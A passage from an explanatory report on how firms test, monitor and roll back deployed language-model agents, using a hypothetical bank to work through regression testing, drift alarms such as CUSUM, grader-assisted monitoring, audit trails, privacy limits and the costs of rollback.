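| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

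Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to improve or decline, so answers to the bank's routine enquiries would probably change less. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A customer reading a reply might not notice such differences, but they can stop a program that expects an exact format.

One team's upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a system that turned questions from analysts and account managers into requests to other software. The team had moved from Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then 4.0 without trouble, according to The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production*. But Sonnet 4.5 began putting parts of the request into a field meant for a plain description, which led to wrong filters and downstream failures. The team rolled back, but had to requalify the whole system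 to do so. The Executive Brief's *Claude 4.5 folded post_body into description, breaking JSON contracts and reports* explains that the team had no test for the fault because nobody had imagined it.

Going back to an older model can also cause failures. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, found that reverting a successful upgrade can break more cases than the upgrade did. This can happen when the upgrade fixed more cases than it broke. In the mathematics results above, the move to GPT-5.5 made answers reliably worse on 6% of the questions and reliably better on 17%, so a firm that went back to GPT-5.4 would lose the improvement on that 17%.

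Firms may also depend on an intermediary such as GitHub, whose coding assistant, Copilot, offers models from several suppliers. On 13 January 2026, a configuration error during a model update caused Copilot requests to fail for 46 minutes, at an average rate of 18% and a peak of 100%, according to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Hit 100% Error Rate During January Outage*. GitHub's status log (2026) shows that the company rolled back the change within 24 minutes of starting its investigation. Full recovery took longer because OpenAI was having problems at the same time, which GitHub could not fix with a rollback.

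A supplier can change a model without changing its name. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model, so whether it was a regression depends on which version a user had before.

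Suppliers also retire models. OpenAI will stop serving GPT-5 and o3 to firms that use its programming interface on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A bank that has upgraded from GPT-5 will then be unable to roll back to it. Customers occasionally get a retirement reversed, as they did in August 2025 after GPT-4o's sudden removal from ChatGPT broke familiar workflows, according to Hron (2025), chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters.

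### What the remedies cost

The bank can pin its model by requesting an exact version instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer one. The bank can then choose when to change, until that version is no longer available. Anthropic freezes its pinned versions and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring one, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). When a version is retired, the bank has to migrate on the supplier's schedule, perhaps at a higher price. Moving from GPT-5 mini to the replacement OpenAI recommends raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output, according to TecAdmin. The bank could avoid retirements by running an open model on its own servers, but it would have to maintain them.

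Pinning would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 bugs, because they arose in the serving infrastructure rather than in the models. Such faults are hard to identify from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. A single failure could equally come from randomness in the model's output.

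*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results changes, and after major changes to the documents being searched. One enquiry may involve several model calls, such as a safety check, a rewrite of the search query and a formatting step. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises retesting each of these calls when the model changes.

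Running the tests would cost the bank little compared with grading them by hand. Suppose it has 2,000 test cases and runs each one ten times, with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per run. At the December 2026 prices TecAdmin lists for GPT-6.2 Sol, a run costs 1.5 cents and the whole test costs $300, or about $31,000 a year for two tests a week. Checking all 20,000 answers by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 330 hours per test. The bank would therefore need automatic grading, and staff to keep the agreed answers up to date. Running each case once would save little money and make the results much less reliable. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

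Testing a 40-line prompt by removing one line at a time takes 40 additional tests, which cost about $12,000. Even if none of the lines mattered, about two would appear to at the usual 5% significance level. The method can also miss lines that duplicate each other, since removing one of two lines that ask for brevity may leave the replies just as short. Removing each line from the full prompt is still better than testing each line by itself, because Anthropic's word limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

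In a soak period, a company runs a change with limited use for days or weeks before releasing it widely. This gives unusual faults time to appear, including those that occur only after an hour's pause. But Anthropic tested its word limits internally for several weeks without noticing the harm, so more time helps only if the company measures the right thing with the right users. A soak period also delays every improvement. With two changes a week and a two-week soak, the bank would have about four changes running at once and need to assign them to customers separately and at random to tell their effects apart. The bank might exempt urgent repairs, but repairs can also expose faults, as one did with Anthropic's compiler bug.

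Some reversals can be automatic. In June 2026, a faulty configuration change made several models unavailable in Copilot, and GitHub (2026) reverted it. The company said it was working on gradual rollouts for such changes and on software that would reverse any change that caused a sudden drop in the number of available models. The bank could use similar software for failures that are easy to count, such as database errors. To automatically reverse a change that made its agent forgetful, it would first need a reliable way to measure forgetfulness in live conversations.

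## Monitoring after launch

Most software monitoring measures errors, delays and load. A monitor may also send regular test requests to check that the service responds. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a Microsoft monitor that raises an alarm if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. The alert listed the failed calls by type, and one entry showed that an application's access keys had expired, so engineers could see what to fix.

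The agent in the earlier example, which keeps quoting a $30 overdraft fee after the bank has cut it to $10, could give the wrong fee to every customer who asked without triggering an alarm. Each reply arrives within seconds, the software reports success, and server load is normal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "operational" monitoring for tracking measures like these. It distinguishes this from functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended.

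A language model can also turn a technical error into a fluent answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries. A logging bug saved an error page in place of the material the assistant was meant to analyse. The model then wrote a report on a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and all the automated tests passed.

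Wu documented 22 failures over eight weeks that gave no usable warning, even though the system had more than 4,000 tests. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output discovered about 70% of them. The data cover one system, described by its own operator, and exclude failures that did give a usable warning, so the 70% does not show how often monitors miss failures in general.

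### Signals that an answer was wrong

The bank has several other ways to learn that its agent is giving wrong answers. The delays below are rough estimates for the bank.

| Signal | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Seconds | Few customers give them, and a wrong answer may please |
| Model graders | Minutes | A grader may make the same mistake as the agent |
| Sampled human review | A day or more | Small samples miss rare failures |
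| Complaints | Hours to weeks | Customers must notice the error and bother to report it |
| Business outcomes | Weeks to months | Many other things affect them |

Whether customers complain depends on the direction of the error. If the agent tells a customer to expect a $30 fee and the bank charges $10, the customer has little reason to complain. If the agent quotes $10 and the bank charges $30, the customer will probably complain, but only after seeing the statement.

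Teams get user ratings quickly but learn little from them. A participant in one of the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners, one of whom worked on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down does not show which one occurred. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons. Another practitioner described users who were delighted by behaviour that the engineers considered a bug.

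Human reviewers can recognise a wrong answer that pleased the customer if they know the right one. They can look up the overdraft fee, but they may have to wait months to see how advice on whether to consolidate three loans turned out. A model grader is faster and cheaper, but it will mark $30 as correct if it checks the agent against the same outdated fee document.

The bank can test its reviewers and graders by slipping in conversations with known errors and counting how many they find. Wu similarly broke the assistant on purpose to see whether each check raised an alarm. This was worthwhile because 67 checks had been running empty commands for months while appearing to pass.

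Business outcomes are the hardest to interpret. If fewer customers call the bank after using the agent, the agent may have solved their problems, or the customers may have given up. Pan and colleagues studied one AI insurance agent whose team learned of mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

### Microsoft's incident records

The largest study of how companies discover such failures uses Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of incidents at the company's generative AI cloud services with an equal number at its other services.

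| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor-reported incidents that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to end an incident, in relative units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors for the AI services missed more incidents and raised more false alarms than monitors for other services, partly because the AI services were new. Of the AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview. Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service, and the monitors were less varied. There were about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services.

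Incidents at the AI services lasted 72% longer on average, partly because the same symptom could have many causes. A strange reply might come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a badly written prompt. Reports from people also reached the wrong team somewhat more often than reports from monitors, which usually name the failing service.

Chen and colleagues studied a smaller set of high-severity incidents in depth. In 14.5% of them, the service returned a bad result without reporting an error. Most of these involved poor replies, but malfunctioning content filters accounted for 3.8% of all the incidents in this set. Some filters let harmful text through, while others blocked legitimate requests. Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents with a rollback, reverting code or software libraries in 8.9% and settings in 6.3%. Another 19.7% ended without intervention. These are shares of incidents,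 so they cannot be compared with the 74% of firms in Sinch's survey that had ever rolled back an agent.

These data come from one company and end before most firms had deployed an agent. Newer figures from Microsoft look better. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. Monitors detected about 74% of them before a customer reported a problem, compared with 61.7% in the earlier study.

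The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newer study covers only serious incidents in the software that runs the models. All 156 incidents produced a standard web error code, and only about five involved invalid output. In one case, a speech model's malformed output registered as an error because other software could not read it. A well-formed wrong answer would not have registered. The study is good evidence that monitors can find most crashes and timeouts, but it provides little evidence of how well they find false statements. Repairs could be slow even with good detection. In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve.

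### How teams check their agents

Most teams rely on people to find wrong answers. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the surveyed systems for which they had an answer depended on human evaluation, and 75% of the case-study teams had no benchmark set. Without one, a team has no fixed standard for checking whether an agent has become worse since launch.

In some deployments, people check every output before it has any effect. For example, an agent may suggest a repair to a computer system that an engineer then approves and carries out. This is also a form of monitoring, since the engineer sees each mistake as it happens. Checking every output is much less practical for the bank's million daily conversations.

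All the case-study teams that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each reply a confidence score, and experts reviewed the replies with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample let them find wrong replies with high scores, which they would otherwise miss. This approach can still take a lot of expert time. If 1% of the bank's conversations received low scores and each review took three minutes, experts would need 500 hours a day.

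A team can find a problem without knowing how to fix it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 and found that 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Sometimes the result was too vague. One tester called a chatbot patronising, and the team accepted this but could not tell from the remark whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Numerical scores were also hard to act on, because a low score could come from the prompt, the model, the search for relevant documents, or several of these together.

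Some teams had also never decided how they would respond to a bad result. One practitioner asked colleagues what they would do if the chatbot scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers matched the source documents. The best answer was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another practitioner described findings that arrived so late in development that the team launched anyway and never fixed the known problems.

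The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' professional networks, so 17 out of 19 is not an estimate for the whole industry. But any system with many interacting parts could plausibly have the same difficulty. One team reduced it by linking every test to a specific requirement, so that a failed test showed what had gone wrong. The bank could do the same by scoring separately whether the agent found the current fee document and whether it quoted the document correctly.

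### How long a drift alarm takes

Suppose the failure rate of the bank's agent rises from 0.5% to 1% of conversations. Staff review 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, so they find one failure a day on average before the change and two afterwards. Finding two failures in one day doesn't prove that the rate has risen, because reviewers would find at least that many on about a quarter of days at the old rate. The bank has to combine results from several days.

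A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let x_t be the number of failures that reviewers find on day t. The bank keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 1 − 0.5)

Each day, the bank adds the number of failures found to a running score and subtracts 1.5, which is the one failure it normally expects plus an allowance of 0.5. With the allowance, the amount subtracted is halfway between the old average and the new one. The bank resets any score below zero to zero, so a long run of good days cannot hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 5. If reviewers find 2, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2 failures over six days, the scores are 0.5, 2, 1.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and the alarm sounds on the sixth day.

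After the failure rate doubles, the score rises by an average of 0.5 a day, so it takes roughly ten days to reach 5. While the change goes undetected, about 100,000 conversations fail, about 50,000 more than at the old rate. If the failure rate doesn't change, the rule gives a false alarm about once every nine or ten months.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed language models as this kind of problem, with the threshold chosen to balance false alarms against delay. If the bank lowered its threshold from 5 to 3, it would detect the change in about six days but would get a false alarm roughly every two months. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to closer review, but too high if it takes the agent offline. Xie suggests recalibration, a switch to a fallback, an audit, human review, and suspending one feature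 as responses to an alarm.

The size of the change matters more than the threshold. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, reviewers reading 200 conversations a day would find about ten failures a day, and the alarm would usually sound on the first day. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 harms ten customers a day, but the reviewers would see it only about once every 500 days. To catch such rare faults, the bank depends on complaints and on automatic checks of specific actions.

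#### More reviews

If the bank reviewed 2,000 conversations a day, it would expect to find ten failures a day before the change and 20 afterwards. If it subtracted 15 a day and kept the threshold at 5, false alarms would remain about as rare, but the average delay would fall to just under two days. About 17,000 conversations would fail before the alarm instead of 100,000. At three minutes per review, the reviews would take 100 hours of work a day instead of ten.

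Choosing the conversations more carefully is cheaper. Suppose all 5,000 additional daily failures concern overdraft fees, the subject of 5% of conversations. The failure rate within those 50,000 conversations then rises by ten percentage points. If the bank reserved 40 of its 200 daily reviews for overdraft questions, reviewers would find about four additional failures a day and probably recognise the problem within a day or two. This works only if the bank has chosen the right subject in advance, so it should still review a random sample of everything else.

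These calculations assume that reviewers are always right and that failures are independent, but failures often cluster. A fee page that is unavailable for one afternoon might cause five failures in that day's sample and none afterward, which would push the score close to the threshold even though nothing had permanently changed. Xie argues that monitoring methods should allow for this dependence, including how customers and the agent react to each other.

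#### Noisy model graders

A model grader could check all million conversations, but it would make mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. If the true failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, the share of conversations flagged rises from 5.4% to 5.9%. With a million conversations a day, that increase is far too large to be chance. But the bank would see the same increase if the agent had not changed and the grader's false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 5.4%, perhaps because customers had started writing longer messages.

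The bank can combine the grader with its human reviews to tell these apart. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a method that starts from the grader's failure rate on a large number of unreviewed cases. It then uses a few human-reviewed cases to measure how far the grader is off, and corrects the estimate by that amount. In its simplest form:

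estimated failure rate = grader's rate on unreviewed cases + (human rate − grader's rate on the reviewed cases)

If the grader flags 5.9% of all conversations and 5.5% of the reviewed sample, but people find failures in only 1% of that sample, the grader's flag rate there is 4.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 5.9% gives an estimated failure rate of 1.4%. The full method also adjusts the grader's weight, so that a poor grader has little influence. If the human labels are correct and come from a random sample, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however bad the grader is.

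The benefit depends on the grader's accuracy. If 1% of conversations fail, the grader described above, which wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, would make 200 human reviews about as informative as 230 without it. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the 200 reviews would be about as informative as 1,000, which would shorten the delay to roughly three days.

Zhang and colleagues found that using a grader alongside human labels made the alarm come modestly sooner in a test on a language model. The model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 the researchers gave it questions it could not answer correctly. Each step supplied one question with a human label and 15 without. The model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with a grader's help. Better graders led to earlier alarms, from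 about step 509 with the weakest to 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on images, a method that used no human labels did not raise the alarm during the experiment.

The method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a decline in an agent that has run well for a long time. After 100 days at 0.5% and ten days at 1%, the average is only 0.55%. The bank would have to restart the average regularly, or feed the corrected daily estimates into a rule such as CUSUM, which does not let old successes offset recent failures.

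### What an audit trail must hold

An alarm signals to the bank that something has changed. To find out what changed, engineers need an audit trail with records complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and why.

A transcript is rarely enough to show why an agent made a mistake. If the agent quotes the old $30 fee, it may have retrieved an outdated document, misread the current one, or found nothing and guessed. Each cause needs a different repair, but the transcript looks the same in all three cases. The bank can tell them apart if it saved a copy of the passages when the agent retrieved them. Engineers also need the exact versions of the model, system prompt, tools and guardrail settings to rerun the request. They should rerun it several times, because the model may not repeat the mistake on every run.

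For an agent that takes actions, the trail must include every tool call, the account involved, the reply and how long it took. In the earlier example, a change of address timed out and the agent told the customer that nothing had changed. The tool's log would show an error after ten seconds, and only the database's log would show that the change had gone through two seconds later. An engineer can connect these records if they share a reference number. The bank should also record the result of each guardrail and the name of anyone who approved an action. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a check missed the failure or never ran.

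The records engineers need to diagnose a problem are often scattered. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when the parts of a system run in different places. A bank that rents its model also cannot see the supplier's logs. Without complete records, engineers may never find the cause of a problem, though even complete records would not make every diagnosis quick, as Anthropic's slow search for the causes of the Claude Code regressions showed.

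Wu recommends that every incident report also record how long the failure went unnoticed and who or what revealed it. The bank can then see whether its customers keep finding problems before its monitors do, and which kinds of failure the monitors miss.

### How privacy rules limit review

The records most useful for diagnosis also contain the most personal data. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Contracts impose other obligations. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that firms may need consent to share activity logs, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

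Deleting records early limits which failures the bank can investigate. If it deleted conversations after 30 days, a drift alarm that took ten days to go off would leave enough time to investigate. But the longest failure in Wu's study went unnoticed for 60 days, and by then the bank would have deleted the records of how it began.

Removing names and account numbers protects customers but can hide the failure. If the bank replaces every account number with the same row of asterisks, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent gave a customer her own balance or somebody else's. Leaks of this kind were the most common reason for rollbacks in Sinch's survey. The bank could instead replace each account number with a consistent code, so that a reviewer can see that the customer's account is A and the balance came from account B. The records would still not be anonymous, since the times and details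 of a conversation may identify someone.

Consent rules can also bias the sample. If only some customers allow the bank to read their conversations, the failure rate found in review applies only to those customers. Automatic checks that compare account numbers without showing them to anyone can cover the other customers, but they detect only failures that the bank has defined in advance.

### Whether weak monitoring raises or lowers the number of rollbacks

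Weak monitoring may cause rollbacks, because a failure can harm more customers while it goes unnoticed. It can also make the number of rollbacks lower than it should be, because a company cannot withdraw an agent over a failure it does not know about.

Suppose 100 firms with good monitoring and 100 with weak monitoring each have one serious failure in a year. The firms with good monitoring discover 90 of their failures and withdraw the agent in half of those cases, for 45 rollbacks. The firms with weak monitoring discover only 60, so withdrawing the agent at the same rate would produce 30 rollbacks. To reach 45, they would have to withdraw it in 75% of the cases they discover. That could happen if late discovery made the damage much worse, for instance if an agent quoted the wrong fee for ten days instead of two.

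Weak monitoring can therefore raise or lower the rollback count, but it does not readily explain why firms with fully mature guardrails report more rollbacks than average. If those firms also monitor well, as Sinch assumes when it attributes their higher rate to better detection, they should discover problems earlier, when a repair is more likely to be enough. The higher rate would then have to come from failures that other firms never discover.

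The evidence on detection offers only limited support for that. At Microsoft, engineers and customers reported many of the incidents that monitors had missed, so poor monitors often only delayed discovery. In Wu's study, even the longest silent failure was discovered after two months. Neither study can include failures that remain undiscovered, and there may be many of them. But if most failures are eventually discovered, weak monitoring would lower the share of firms that have ever had a rollback mainly among those that launched their first agent only a few months before the survey.

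## Why a detected failure leads to a rollback

When a company discovers a failure in a live AI system, it can roll the system back, restrict what the system does, or leave it running while engineers repair it. Most serious failures do not end in a rollback. At Microsoft, only 15.2% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied ended that way. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the system will do before the repair is ready and how much the company would lose by switching it off.

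### Twelve leaks an hour

Suppose the hypothetical bank also runs a smaller agent for business customers, and staff discover that it reveals other firms' account details about 12 times an hour. Each leak costs the bank $500 on average, mostly in compensation and staff time. Engineers expect to need 40 hours to find the cause. If the bank leaves the agent running until then, it can expect 480 leaks, costing $240,000.

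Withdrawing the agent for 40 hours costs $50,000. Of this, $20,000 is the fixed cost of redirecting customers and calling in staff, and $30,000 pays 25 people $30 an hour to answer enquiries. The bank may also have two cheaper options.

| Option | Leaks | Cost of leaks | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | 480 | $240,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Withdraw the agent | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
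| Switch off account lookups | 40 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| Return to last week's version | 12 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Switching off account lookups costs $32,000 if the lookup tool causes 11 of every 12 leaks and staff can handle those enquiries for $300 an hour. This is cheaper than withdrawing the agent completely because the agent keeps answering all other enquiries. However, withdrawal would be cheaper if more than about two leaks an hour continued. If the tool caused only half the leaks, switching off lookups would cost $132,000.

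The engineers may not know whether the tool is responsible. They could switch it off for two hours and withdraw the agent if the leaks continue. If they were wrong about the tool, the total cost would be about $61,000, so the trial is worthwhile if they think it has at least a 38% chance of stopping the leaks. If the bank needed a day to notice that the leaks were continuing, they would have to be 88% sure that switching off the tool would stop them.

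Leaving the agent running makes more sense when its failures are less severe. If it were misstating branch opening hours and each mistake cost $5, 480 mistakes would cost $2,400, which would not justify spending $50,000 to prevent them.

Leaving the agent running also costs less if the diagnosis is quick, because withdrawing it has a fixed cost. In this example, the two options cost the same if the diagnosis takes a little under four hours. But estimates of how long a diagnosis will take can be badly wrong, as when Anthropic took more than a week to find its caching bug. If the bank's diagnosis took a week, leaving the agent running would cost about $1 million and withdrawing it $146,000. A manager who is unsure how long the diagnosis will take therefore has good reason to withdraw the agent.

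Returning to last week's version is cheapest if that version does not have the fault and engineers can restore it within an hour. If the leaks come from a change to the database, the old version will leak too. Restoring it may also take longer than an hour, as it did with GPT-4o, which took OpenAI about 24 hours. If the bank took that long and the leaks declined steadily over that time, the leaks would cost $72,000, and withdrawing the agent immediately would be cheaper.

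Legal duties can lead a firm to roll back a system whatever the costs. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report must describe what the firm has done or proposes to do about the breach. This gives the bank a reason to stop the agent, since it would not want to report that it had knowingly left the agent running.

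The decision also depends on who is allowed to make it. If the engineer on duty has to wait eight hours overnight for an executive's approval, the additional leaks cost $48,000, almost as much as withdrawing the agent for all 40 hours. For agents that act without human approval, the research firm Gartner (2026) recommends clear ownership, fast rollback, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent when a measurement passes a set limit.

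Who has the authority to decide can also distort the choice. A manager who answers for the staffing budget but not for privacy may keep the agent running too long, while a security officer who is blamed for leaks but not for long queues may withdraw it too readily. Two firms with the same failure and the same guardrails can therefore give different answers to a survey about rollbacks.

### More rollbacks, less harm

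Better detection can increase the number of rollbacks and still reduce the total harm. Suppose 100 agents each develop a fault that costs $6,000 an hour, like the one above. With weak monitoring, their operators discover 40 of the faults after 100 hours and withdraw those agents. The other 60 faults last 200 hours, until an unrelated update removes them. With good monitoring, the operators discover 90 faults after ten hours, and the other ten last 200 hours.

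| | Weak monitoring | Good monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rollbacks | 40 | 90 |
| Cost of leaks | $96 million | $17.4 million |
| Cost of withdrawals | $2 million | $4.5 million |
| Total | $98 million | $21.9 million |

Rollbacks more than double, but the total cost falls by over three quarters. A firm that judged its safety team by the number of rollbacks would prefer the weak monitoring.

The bank may still need a rollback even if it discovers the fault early. It cannot undo past leaks, so the choice depends on the next 40 hours, which will cost $240,000 whether it discovers the fault on the first day or the tenth. Early discovery helps to avoid a rollback mainly when it makes the cause easier to find. For example, if the leaks began an hour after somebody edited the prompt, the engineers know to check that edit first.

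### Staged rollouts and automatic stop rules

A staged rollout limits how many customers a faulty version can reach before anyone decides how to respond. Suppose a new version of the bank's main agent, which handles a million conversations a day, harms a customer in one of every 1,000 conversations. An automatic rule stops the release once the bank has recorded ten incidents, but the bank learns of each incident a day after it happens.

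| Release plan | Conversations with the new version | Customers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,010,000 | 1,010 |
| 1% until the rule stops it | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1% for a day, then 10% | 110,000 | 110 |

If the bank releases the version to everyone, ten customers are harmed in the first 15 minutes and another 1,000 before the bank learns of the tenth incident. If the version gets only 1% of traffic, the first ten incidents occur over a day, and only ten more occur before the bank learns of the tenth.

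If detection were immediate, the version would harm ten customers under any of these plans, and the full release would stop sooner. Staging therefore compensates for slow detection, and it works best if each stage lasts longer than detection takes. OpenAI extended its April 2025 update of GPT-4o to all users in about a day, but did not conclude that something was wrong until two days later.

The bank's stop rule should also compare the two versions' incident rates over the same period. If the old version harms a customer in one of every 10,000 conversations, it causes ten incidents every two and a half hours at full traffic, so a fixed limit of ten would stop a release that was no worse than its predecessor. Very rare faults will still get through, because at 1% of traffic, a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 would take about 100 days to cause ten incidents.

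Some firms begin with invited users. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, a November 2026 press release, announced a personal assistant that makes purchases and bookings for customers. Klarna opened it to a small group and let others join a waitlist. Starting with a small group limits the damage from a fault, though such volunteers are not typical customers.

#### Automated approval of releases

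Automated checks can also approve a release, but many firms have doubts about relying on them alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let some changes go live on automated evaluations alone or were building systems to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July.

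The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points, and these were self-selected readers and panel members, with a different group each month. More of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, but this does not explain the fall, since the figure among those decision-makers also dropped, from 88% to 61%.

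Other results suggest that the two groups differed in ways the survey did not measure. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is hard to believe that practice changed that much. In an earlier wave, described by Machine Learning Times, about two-thirds were willing to rely on automated evaluation, though that may be a share of a different set of respondents. Firms may well have become more cautious, but these surveys are weak evidence of how much.

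They have reason to be cautious. Plumb also reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen an agent or language-model feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the previous 12 months.

### Why the number of reversals says little

Software engineers have long measured the change failure rate, which is the share of changes to a live system that cause a failure and need a rollback or an urgent repair. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, tracks this rate, along with how often teams release changes and how quickly they recover from failures.

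Suppose one team at the bank makes 200 changes to the main agent in a year and rolls back four of them, each after ten minutes at 1% of traffic. Its change failure rate is 2%, and the faulty versions handle about 280 conversations in total. Another team makes ten changes and rolls back one, after three days at full traffic. Its change failure rate is 10%, and the faulty version handles three million conversations.

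The careful team has four times as many reversals. The change failure rate correctly ranks it ahead, but only by a factor of five, while the number of conversations exposed differs by a factor of more than 10,000. Either team would count as a "yes" in Sinch's survey if it blamed a governance failure. To compare firms, a researcher would need to know how many changes each firm made, how many customers each faulty change reached, and how long it lasted.

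### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only what the system does next. If the system has already shown a bank customer another firm's account details, the bank can ask the customer to delete them, but it cannot make the customer forget them or be sure that no copy remains.

A rollback also does not undo completed transactions. If a faulty agent has changed addresses in the bank's database, the wrong addresses stay there after the bank restores the earlier version. If the agent handled 10,000 changes in a day and got 1% wrong, reversing them all would correct 100 records and spoil 9,900. The bank needs logs that show which changes were wrong, and even then it cannot recall a card already posted to a wrong address.

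Customers may also have relied on what the agent told them. Someone who took out a loan because the agent quoted the wrong fee still has the loan, and the bank may be liable, as Air Canada was when its chatbot gave a customer a false refund rule. Other people come to depend on a particular version, as some users did on GPT-4o, so withdrawing it causes them a new problem.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Civil society critics objected that the closure offered no redress for harms that would continue, according to *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026). The app's content had included deepfakes of well-known people (IBTimes UK, 2026). Closing an app does not remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere.

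A company may also have dismissed the people who would take over the work. If the bank withdrew its main agent and even a tenth of the million daily conversations went to staff, at six minutes each, it would need about 1,250 full-time staff. In Sinch's survey, 35% of respondents reported more work for human agents after an AI agent failed, according to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*. Without spare staff, a firm may have to restrict a faulty agent or keep it running instead of withdrawing it.

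### Cost, poor service and low use

Companies also reverse AI projects for reasons unrelated to safety. In two of the best-known examples, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna changed their staffing but did not withdraw an AI system.

Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 90 jobs but later decided to keep 45 of them, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank's voice bot triages incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank had said calls fell by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported, and the Finance Sector Union took its dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for months.

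These accounts do not say that the bank withdrew the bot, and the bank's use of AI has since grown. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of outsourced chat workers had lost their jobs.

Klarna's reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new hiring scheme had only two freelance agents at the time and the company still called itself "AI-first". Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", and promised that customers could always reach a person.

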